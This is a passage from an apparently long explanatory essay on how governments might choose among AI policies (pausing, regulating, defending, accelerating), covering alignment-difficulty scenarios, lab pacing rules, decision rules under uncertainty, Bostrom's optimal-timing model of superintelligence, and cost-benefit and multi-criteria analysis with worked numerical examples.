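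They rate the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4–7, developers would need experimental methods, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8–10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. They count arrival in under 5 years as short, 5–20 years as medium and more than 20 years as long.

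Cooperative development does best when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time before transformative AI arrives. With enough time, the researchers prefer it however hard alignment is, because safer kinds of AI or better international cooperation may emerge. They rule it out when time is very short, because the pressure to race would be too strong. Strategic advantage suits cases where time is fairly short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. If alignment is very hard, they consider a moratorium the only viable strategy unless there is a long time left. A moratorium also becomes more attractive when transformative AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easier, because society would have had little time to prepare for misuse.

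The researchers treat all three strategies as feasible, although they think governments would be hardest to persuade of a moratorium and easiest to persuade of cooperative development. They also assume that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the three. They call this assumption unrealistic and make it only to isolate the effect of the two unknowns. Someone who thinks a national race would lead to war should start with a strong objection to strategic advantage, and weaken it slightly if time is short.

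In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. In the group's example, AI surpasses top human experts at virtually everything 18 months later if companies go at full speed. If those forecasts are about right, the comparison can leave out the long periods, and the choice of strategy depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

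Convergence Analysis shows which strategy is better in each case, but not how much worse the wrong choice would be. One critic objected that a failure of alignment would do far more harm than an unnecessary moratorium. If so, even a modest chance that alignment is hard could justify a moratorium.

The researchers conceded much of this in their reply. Their preferences describe what is best for someone who already knows the difficulty and the time available, and they agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more. But they did not accept that a moratorium is the safe choice. They argued that, if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium that slowed only the most careful developers would be "the worst of all worlds", because those developers would lose their lead and their chance to build defences.

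*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful, arguing that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant positive difference. It accepts that new evidence could outweigh the case for particular restraints. A fuller comparison could treat who stays out of a partial pause as a third unknown, since the pause's effect depends on it.

### Rules for slowing the labs

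The AI Futures Project published its proposal about a week after the July letter from employees of frontier companies. It lists four measures that the US government could impose without waiting for China:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
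3. An age rule, under which companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. A risk cap, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

The group would begin with the simplest measure and work towards the risk cap, using either the minimum shares or the age rule on the way. It considers a well-run risk cap ideal because the cap rewards anything that makes AI safer, including methods that involve no delay. But risk estimates are subjective. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group also admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

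Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies versions of these four rules and adds two more. One is a pause that moves the freed research computing into safety work. The other is a minimum for safety research that comes entirely out of the customers' share. Gan asks whether a regulator who doesn't know how much protection a month of safety research provides can promise to limit both danger and delay.

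In the model, a lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI stronger. Danger comes both from having a powerful model in use and from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

monthly danger = (danger of the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger.

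The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A well-regulated pace would cut that chance to about 40%. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so the regulator can add 12 months of delay before the leader loses its lead. That gives the lab 30 months in total.

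Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's limit allows, so the lab has to halve the danger nearly six times. If it did nothing but safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months, which fits into the 30 months available. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as the example implies, the reduction would take too long and no rule could keep both promises.

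A workable plan needs safety research to be somewhat more productive than that. The lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, 12 months late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the example implies. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

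The loss over five years is only 13%, even though customers get nothing for the first 30 months, because AI services in the model are far more valuable in the later years. A patient or business that needs them in the first year would fare much worse. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the example implies, it could reach the same 8% risk while giving up only 4.1% of five-year services. Evidence about safety research is therefore valuable to customers as well as to people who worry about catastrophe.

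The 8% is not a forecast, because the AI Futures Project gave its 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match them. The productivity thresholds stay the same if the full-speed risk starts at 25%, 10% or 5%, because the limit on danger falls in proportion to that risk.

The plan reduces risk by fewer percentage points when the starting risk is lower. If risk falls in the same proportion, a 10% risk at full speed would drop to about 1%. Customers would then give up the same 13% of services for a reduction of about 9 percentage points instead of 67. Gan reports services and risk separately and doesn't say how much risk reduction would justify a given loss of services, so two people who accept every number in the model can still disagree about whether to adopt the plan.

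The rules also differ in what happens if safety research is less productive than expected. Pauses and minimum shares fix the delay in advance, so the risk ends up higher, whereas a risk cap extends the delay until the risk falls to the cap. A cap that causes a 12-month delay at the expected productivity causes a 25-month delay at half that productivity and a 52-month delay at a quarter. A government that mainly fears China will want to know the delay in advance, while one that mainly fears losing control of AI will want to know the risk.

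Slowing down can even make things worse. If safety research produced nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the age rule by 16.8, because the lab would spend more months with dangerous models and learn nothing about making them safer. The forecast that slower is safer therefore depends on people learning something useful in the extra time.

### When a rival keeps going

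Gan's model has one lab, which obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind. The rival gets about 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops and needs about 12 months to catch up.

If the rival keeps racing, a risk cap or an age rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. Both rules delay the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets the rival catch up at a dangerous stage. A ranking of strategies based on one country's labs can therefore change once the analysis includes a second country.

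The two countries could agree to pause together. Both would gain from the lower risk, but both would be tempted to cheat. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the pause. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a rival that cheats would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but less than 6 months two years later. Because the other country has less time to respond, deterrence takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of the pause.

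Verified safety research by both countries would extend this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold even at the start. These estimates rest on assumed costs and benefits, so they are much less reliable than the general point that a pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. Fithian and Holliday's ten-year plan might avoid this problem because it would replace training chips with chips meant only for running models. Forecasting the results of a long pause therefore requires forecasting what happens to the chips.

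### Three ways to choose without agreed odds

Conditional forecasts don't establish which condition holds, and a government may have to choose before anyone knows. The four-option example shows how much its choice then depends on the decision rule it uses.

To keep the arithmetic short, use only the chance of catastrophe and the delay of benefits, and count one percentage point of catastrophe as one year of delay. That exchange rate is a value judgement, and other people would set it higher or lower. Suppose safety research turns out to be either easy or hard. The invented losses are then:

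| Option | Loss if safety is easy | Loss if safety is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 + 10 = 11 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Regulate | 2 + 7 = 9 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| Defend | 2 + 4 = 6 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| Accelerate | 3 + 0 = 3 | 21 + 0 = 21 |

The first number in each sum is the chance of catastrophe in percentage points, and the second is the delay in years. If easy and hard are equally likely, the chances of catastrophe average out to those in the original table, such as 2% for the pause and 12% for accelerate.

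Expected loss is the average of an option's possible losses, weighted by how likely they are. At even odds, the pause has an expected loss of (11 + 13) ÷ 2 = 12. The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose largest loss is smallest, regardless of the odds.

An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option in the same circumstances. If safety is easy, accelerating is best with a loss of 3 and pausing has a loss of 11, so pausing has a regret of 8. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

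| Option | Expected loss at even odds | Largest loss | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 12 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Regulate | 13 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Defend | 13 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerate | 12 | 21 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Pausing and accelerating both have an expected loss of 12 if the hard and easy cases are equally likely. Accelerating has the lowest expected loss if the easy case is more likely, and pausing does if the hard case is more likely. Regulating and defending never have the lowest expected loss.

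Someone who gives "hard" a 40% chance would choose to accelerate, with an expected loss of 10.2 against 11.8 for the pause. Someone who gives it a 60% chance would choose the pause, with an expected loss of 12.2 against 13.8 for accelerating. These two people would campaign against each other, yet each thinks the other's choice is only 1.6 worse than their own.

The pause does best under the worst-case rule because its loss never exceeds 13. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when experts disagree about them, but this also means it would favour the pause even if the chance that safety is hard were one in a thousand. The result also depends on which cases the analyst includes. The pause could lose its advantage if the analyst added a future in which it stops only the careful developers, as Convergence Analysis fears.

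Minimax regret favours regulate, which is close to the best option in both cases. It is 6 worse than accelerate if safety is easy and 4 worse than the pause if safety is hard. The rule suits a government that would accept a moderate mistake to avoid a huge one.

Oddly, however, removing an option that the rule would not have selected can change which option it selects. Suppose Congress decides that a pause is politically impossible and removes it from the list. Regulate becomes the best remaining option if safety is hard, so the regrets in that case fall to 0 for regulate, 3 for defend and 4 for accelerate. The largest regrets are then 6 for regulate, 3 for defend and 4 for accelerate, so the rule now selects defend.

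People who agree on every figure, and even on the exchange rate, can still choose differently because they use different decision rules. Choosing a rule is a value judgement that better forecasts can't settle, because it depends on a person's attitude to being wrong. It helps to agree on the rule before seeing which option it favours.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for cases with far more than two possible futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes propose asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

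Lempert and Popper describe a process that runs in rounds. People propose a strategy they think will hold up and use a computer to challenge it. They can then repair the strategy and test it again. The computer model is used to explore, not to predict. Lempert (2015) says it should map assumptions onto consequences "without privileging any one set of assumptions", and that analysts should look for robust strategies instead of optimal ones.

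Robust decision making shows where a strategy fails, but people still have to decide which failures they can accept. In the four-option example, if a government can tolerate a loss of up to 15, only pausing is acceptable in both cases. If it can tolerate 17, regulating is acceptable too. If it also insists on a loss of no more than 10 when safety is easy, only regulating is acceptable.

Gan ran a test of this kind on the pacing rules, using ten assumptions about how safety research works. The minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with extra safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The risk cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and the age rule's from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. The risk cap, which the AI Futures Project considers ideal, therefore had both the best result and the worst. Someone who wanted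 a rule that lowers the risk under all ten assumptions would choose the minimum shares or the pause with extra safety research.

Policymakers can also apply the idea without a computer model. *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank CFG, tests European policies against five futures: slower progress, dominance by a few firms, a US–China arms race, international cooperation, and AI that automates its own improvement. CFG's evaluators rated more than 40 measures and kept 20, including cyber defences for critical infrastructure, safety research and AI experts in government. They gave extra weight to measures they felt confident about or had put in their personal top ten, so the list partly reflects their preferences. None of the 20 would settle whether to pause or accelerate, but several would help Europe do either.

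Many robust strategies change as evidence comes in. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cost from rising too far. An AI counterpart might be a waiting period between models, which gets longer when safety tests go badly.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers a mathematical argument for such rules. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator about whether a technology is dangerous, but gains more than society does if the technology succeeds or suffers less if it fails. The regulator sets a maximum speed equal to the speed it would choose based on its own information, and updates the limit as it learns more. The company may go slower.

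Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the company might know and want. Intuitively, a company with a reason to hurry slows down only when it has learned something worrying or thinks it soon might, and its caution then also benefits everyone else.

This supports Amodei's call for speed limits as a way to handle companies whose knowledge and motives are hidden. It helps governments less when they disagree about the danger itself. The proof assumes the worst case about what the company knows and wants, but the regulator still has to start from a probability that the technology is harmful.

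Adapting helps most when evidence arrives before the decision. Suppose the government in the four-option example could find out whether safety is easy or hard before choosing. It would accelerate in the easy case, with a loss of 3, and pause in the hard case, with a loss of 13. At even odds, its expected loss would be 8 instead of 12. If waiting added no risk, it would be worth delaying the benefits by up to four years to find out.

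Waiting for evidence is dangerous if AI keeps improving in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last 3 of the 18 months, and the lab first exceeds the limit after about 13 months. A pause that begins later can't undo the danger people have already faced.

One reason to delay a pause is that stronger models may make safety research more productive, an effect that also appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to pause. Gan finds that if safety research became three times as productive over the period and half of what people learned early on stopped being useful, the best time to start a year-long pause would be after about nine months. Waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%.

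## Converting everything into one unit

If a government could express every result of a pause or a subsidy in a single unit, such as dollars, years of life or welfare, it would only have to add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Counting one percentage point of catastrophe risk as one year of delay did this for two quantities. Cost-benefit analysis tries to do it for everything that matters in a decision.

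### Money, life-years and welfare

Economists put a price on a risk of death by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard and would each pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On these invented figures, a safety rule that costs industry $5 million for each death it prevents is worth having.

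Money is an awkward unit for AI policy. Poor people can't pay as much as rich people to avoid a risk, so their deaths count for less unless the analyst corrects for income. The prices are also based on what people pay to avoid tiny risks. Applying the same rate to a 10% risk of death implies that a person would pay $1 million to remove it, and most people don't have $1 million.

A life-year counts the same whoever lives it. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year of poor health counts as less than a year of full health. Welfare covers everything that makes a life go well, including income. But nobody can measure it directly, so the analyst has to assume a formula for it.

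Using a single unit lets the analyst rank all the options and makes the assumptions behind the ranking visible. A critic who thinks the analyst has overstated the losses from delay can change that number and see whether another option comes first. Gan reported risk and lost services separately, which leaves readers to weigh one against the other.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses life-years to work out when people should launch superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

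His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of annihilation) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

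Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. The limit would still be 90% if life expectancy were 400 years. The limit depends more on who gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. The average doesn't show that the other nine would run the risk and gain nothing.

### How long to wait

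Launching now or never are not the only choices, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch, and the risk of annihilation falls by a fixed percentage each year. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows how low the risk should get before launch:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

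As a rough check, suppose the risk is 20% and another year of research would lower it by two percentage points, to 18%. During that year 2.5% of people would die, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses two percentage points. When the risk is below roughly 20%, waiting loses more life-years than it saves.

These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

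| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The original table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.

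Delays are longest when research makes slow but useful progress. Nobody needs to wait long if research makes the launch safer very quickly, and there is little point in waiting if it achieves almost nothing.

### Changing what a year is worth

These delays treat a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to a year of life now. Many analysts instead apply a discount rate, which makes later years count for less. Bostrom tries a rate of 3% a year. He then assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, and finally that extra years lose some of their value as a life gets longer. Each row of this table adds an assumption to the row above:

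| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay | 27.1 years |
| Extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

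Discounting makes such a difference because it reduces the value of a very long life much more than that of an ordinary one. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life count as only about 33 years, while the 40 years that people can expect anyway count as about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%. Someone could accept every forecast in the model and still reject a 50% risk solely because they discount at 3%.

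Bostrom describes the overall pattern as robust because most of the best delays remain modest. That is fair when safety progress is fast. But when progress is slow and the risk is 50%, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as he changes how much a year is worth, and no experiment can establish which value is right.

### Hurry, then pause

In a further model, safety research speeds up once researchers can test the finished system. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. If development keeps to the normal timetable, the best policy is to pause for 9.4 months when the system is ready. If the decision-maker could speed up development as much as she liked, the best policy would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is roughly 10% either way, but the second plan launches the system about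 four and a half years sooner.

Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It combines Accelerate with a late, short version of Pause, so it doesn't fully support either camp. It also requires somebody who can stop at the right moment. If competition would force the lab to launch as soon as the system worked, there would be much less reason to hurry towards that moment.

He warns that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and other matters he considers important. He also lists ways in which a badly implemented pause could do harm:

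- It could come too early, achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again.
- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

He is less worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. One commenter objected that most of the list describes pauses that fail. A realistic comparison counts such failures, but it should also mark down the "hurry, then pause" plan for the chance that the pause never happens.

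### Getting richer at the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones uses welfare as the unit in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

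An example with invented numbers, separate from Jones's and from the four-option example, shows why the relationship between income and welfare matters so much. Suppose each decade of AI doubles everyone's income and brings a 10% chance of extinction. Life at today's income is worth 11 points of welfare, and extinction is worth 0. In one version, every doubling of income adds 2 points. In the other, the first doubling adds 2 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

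| Decades of AI | Chance of survival | Expected welfare if every doubling adds 2 | Expected welfare if the gains halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 81% | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 73% | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 66% | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 59% | 12.4 | 8.8 |

In the first version, the planner runs the AI for four decades and accepts a 34% chance of extinction. In the second, she stops after one decade, when the chance is 10%. If the first doubling added only 1 point, she would never start, because a 90% chance of 12 points is worth 10.8, which is less than the 11 she already has.

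Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers mortality. Extra income matters less to people as they get richer, but they still want to stay alive. Suppose the first decade of AI also doubled the length of a life, raising its value from 13 points to 26. The planner would then accept up to a 58% chance of extinction for that decade. People who expect AI to deliver cheaper goods should therefore accept much less danger than people who expect it to cure ageing, even if both use the same formula.

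### Counting people who don't exist yet

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, and argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would take away 1% of that future. The delay would therefore be worth accepting if it cut the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls Bostrom's claim, from a 2013 paper, that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as 100 million lives.

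An impersonal view doesn't always favour waiting, because other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs those dangers against the danger of launching. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

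The two views differ because they put different yearly risks of waiting into the launch formula. For existing people, the risk is their own death rate, 2.5% a year. For humanity as a whole, it is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, an invented figure, and that superintelligence would almost eliminate it. If the initial AI risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 29 years, when the AI risk reaches 0.9%. Counting only existing people's life-years, the best delay was eight months. Both calculations use the same forecasts of AI risk and safety progress.

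Defenders of the person-affecting view can argue that someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. They can also object that if possible people count, trillions of them would outweigh everyone alive, and a dying patient's interests would hardly matter. But a strict person-affecting view has an ugly consequence too. If everyone alive became infertile but otherwise led a long and happy life, the view implies that humanity's disappearance would be bad only insofar as it made existing people unhappy.

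Even a small concession to future people changes the timing a lot. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the first model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Those people's life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Because life expectancy changes so slowly around the best date, existing people could make the launch much safer by giving up a modest share of their expected years.

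### Opposite rankings from the same table

The invented example shows how the choice of unit affects the ranking of all four options. Assume that the catastrophe, if it happens, kills everyone when the benefits would otherwise have arrived, and that people die at Bostrom's rate until then. The pause option then carries a 2% risk after ten years, and the accelerate option carries a 12% risk immediately.

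| Option | Expected life-years if benefits bring 1,400 years | Expected life-years if benefits bring 60 years | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1,077 | 54.6 | 98% |
| Regulate | 1,111 | 53.8 | 94% |
| Defend | 1,157 | 53.2 | 91% |
| Accelerate | 1,232 | 52.8 | 88% |

Accelerate ranks first and the pause last if AI would bring very long lives, but the order reverses completely if it would bring only 60 years. Both columns count the life-years of existing people, so people who disagree about which column applies disagree about facts. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival ranks the pause first in either case. Her disagreement with someone who counts only existing people is about values.

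The conversion leaves out the spread of power and public control. To include them, somebody would have to say how many life-years they are worth, even if the question may well seem absurd. In the 1,400-year column, regulate is 121 life-years behind accelerate. A person who still prefers regulate because it gives the public more control implicitly values that advantage, minus the loss in the spread of power, at no less than 121 years of each person's life.

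A national unit would change the result again. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis that counts only American lives would include about 4% of the deaths from a global catastrophe, but still include the whole cost of a pause to American companies. If the unit is a lead over China, a cure that Chinese researchers find first could count as a loss, although it would save American patients too.

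Analysts must also decide how much each existing person counts. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving the worst-off extra weight would therefore bring the date forward. The date would move back if years beyond about 70 added little to a life. He rejects that idea because its appeal probably comes from the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

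### What people want besides longer lives

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Many people care about what happens after their death. He suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than accept even a 1% risk.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the discussion of the paper. He said that people want happy lives for their children, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He had left out the wish for the world not to end, which he might address in a later analysis of extinction risk.

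The answer about parents and children is reasonable but incomplete, because most of humanity's descendants aren't alive yet and have no ageing counterparts to weigh against them. Living people can want humanity to continue, so even a person-affecting view could count that wish. If many people hold it strongly, leaving it out understates what they would lose in a catastrophe.

How much governments care about future people is disputed. Bostrom argued that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people, citing the public debt that future generations will have to pay. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The 10% calculation supports the critic, because the launch date moves by a decade even when future people count for much less than current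 people.

Other commenters thought the model left out important possibilities. Superintelligence could go wrong in ways worse than death, for instance if a few people used it to keep everyone else in servitude. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does include the medical possibility, and finds that a major anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although that likelihood could matter as much as the rate of safety progress.

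Häggström also distrusts the disclaimer that the paper covers only existing people. He calls it a "deniability clause" and says Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because policymakers may act on it before any broader analysis appears. Bostrom told commenters who made a similar complaint that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers routinely work out what a single position implies.

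That is a good defence of the calculation. It gives less support to the claim in the paper's conclusion, made without the qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", because a failed operation doesn't kill other patients or prevent their grandchildren from being born.

### Rights, consent and legitimacy

Adding up life-years gives no special weight to rights. One commenter pointed out that this method treats a plan with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to a plan certain to kill 97% of people, if survivors live 1,400 years in both cases. Almost everybody would call the second plan mass murder. Yet someone who cares about humanity's future should find the first plan even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

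Bostrom answered that he meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. Both points are sensible, but the second relies on a moral distinction that a total of life-years can't reflect.

Measured in life-years, a law that delays a cancer treatment is as bad as a factory that causes as many cancers as the treatment would have cured in that time. Commenters disagreed about whether such a law harms patients or only withholds a benefit. A factory owner owes compensation to the people the factory made sick, but a scientist who retires before finding a cure owes patients nothing. A ban on research falls between the two, because it stops people who were willing to help.

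Häggström's main demand is informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A majority vote would still leave a minority facing a risk it had refused, and children and future people couldn't vote. But it would stop a few companies from deciding for everyone.

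Defenders of cost-benefit analysis usually say that it informs a decision without making it. Bostrom gave this answer to Kulveit's complaint that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. The patient makes the final choice, but she can choose better if somebody has worked out the risks and benefits. He also expects the people who actually decide about AI may not have much legitimacy, so he thinks knowing which way to nudge them is useful.

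Defenders can add that refusing to calculate wouldn't avoid the trade-off, because any choice between risk and delay implies an exchange rate. A government can also treat rights and legal requirements as limits that rule out some options at the start, then use the calculation to choose among the rest.

This works well when the limits leave several options open. With superintelligence, the limits might settle the question before the calculation begins. If a launch needs the consent of most of the world and doesn't have it, an extra thousand years of life expectancy can't make it permissible, though it could be a good reason to ask people to agree.

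Economists also defend ordinary projects by arguing that a policy is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. Critics reply that governments often don't pay the compensation. A government that builds a motorway can at least buy new houses for the people whose homes it demolishes, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

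## Weighting the criteria and adding up the scores

Counting life-years assigned no value to the spread of power or to public control. Multi-criteria decision analysis includes such criteria. Analysts score the options on each criterion separately, then weight the scores and add them up. Every option still gets a single number, but how much each criterion counts depends on the decision-maker's own judgement instead of on what people pay to avoid risks.

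Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa set out the method in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Their general version allows for uncertain results and for criteria whose value depends on one another, and usually only specialists can apply it. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, recommends a simpler version for most government decisions. This version leaves out both complications so that more people can use and check it.

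### The additive formula

Each option's total is a weighted average of its scores:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight n × score n)

The weights add up to 100%. If each of the four criteria in the four-option example has a weight of 25%, the pause gets

0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 47.5

Regulate, defend and accelerate also get 47.5. The invented figures produce this tie on purpose, so any ranking of the four has to come from the weights. Moving one percentage point of weight between catastrophe and early benefits is enough to create one:

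| Option | Equal weights | Catastrophe 26%, early benefits 24% | Catastrophe 24%, early benefits 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Regulate | 47.5 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| Defend | 47.5 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Accelerate | 47.5 | 46.5 | 48.5 |

Even equal weights imply specific trade-offs between the criteria. The chance of catastrophe ranges over 10 percentage points and the delay over 10 years, so giving both ranges the same weight treats one percentage point of catastrophe as equivalent to one year of delay. It also treats that percentage point as equivalent to 5 percentage points of computing power outside the three largest developers, or to one point on the panel's scale. Someone who would accept three years of delay to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point has no reason to accept equal weights.

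An option wins whenever its best criterion has more than half the weight. If avoiding catastrophe gets 51%, for example, the pause comes first however the decision-maker divides the other 49%, because its lead over each rival on catastrophe is at least as big as its deficit on any other criterion. It beats accelerate by 100 points on catastrophe, and its largest deficit is 100 points, on early benefits.

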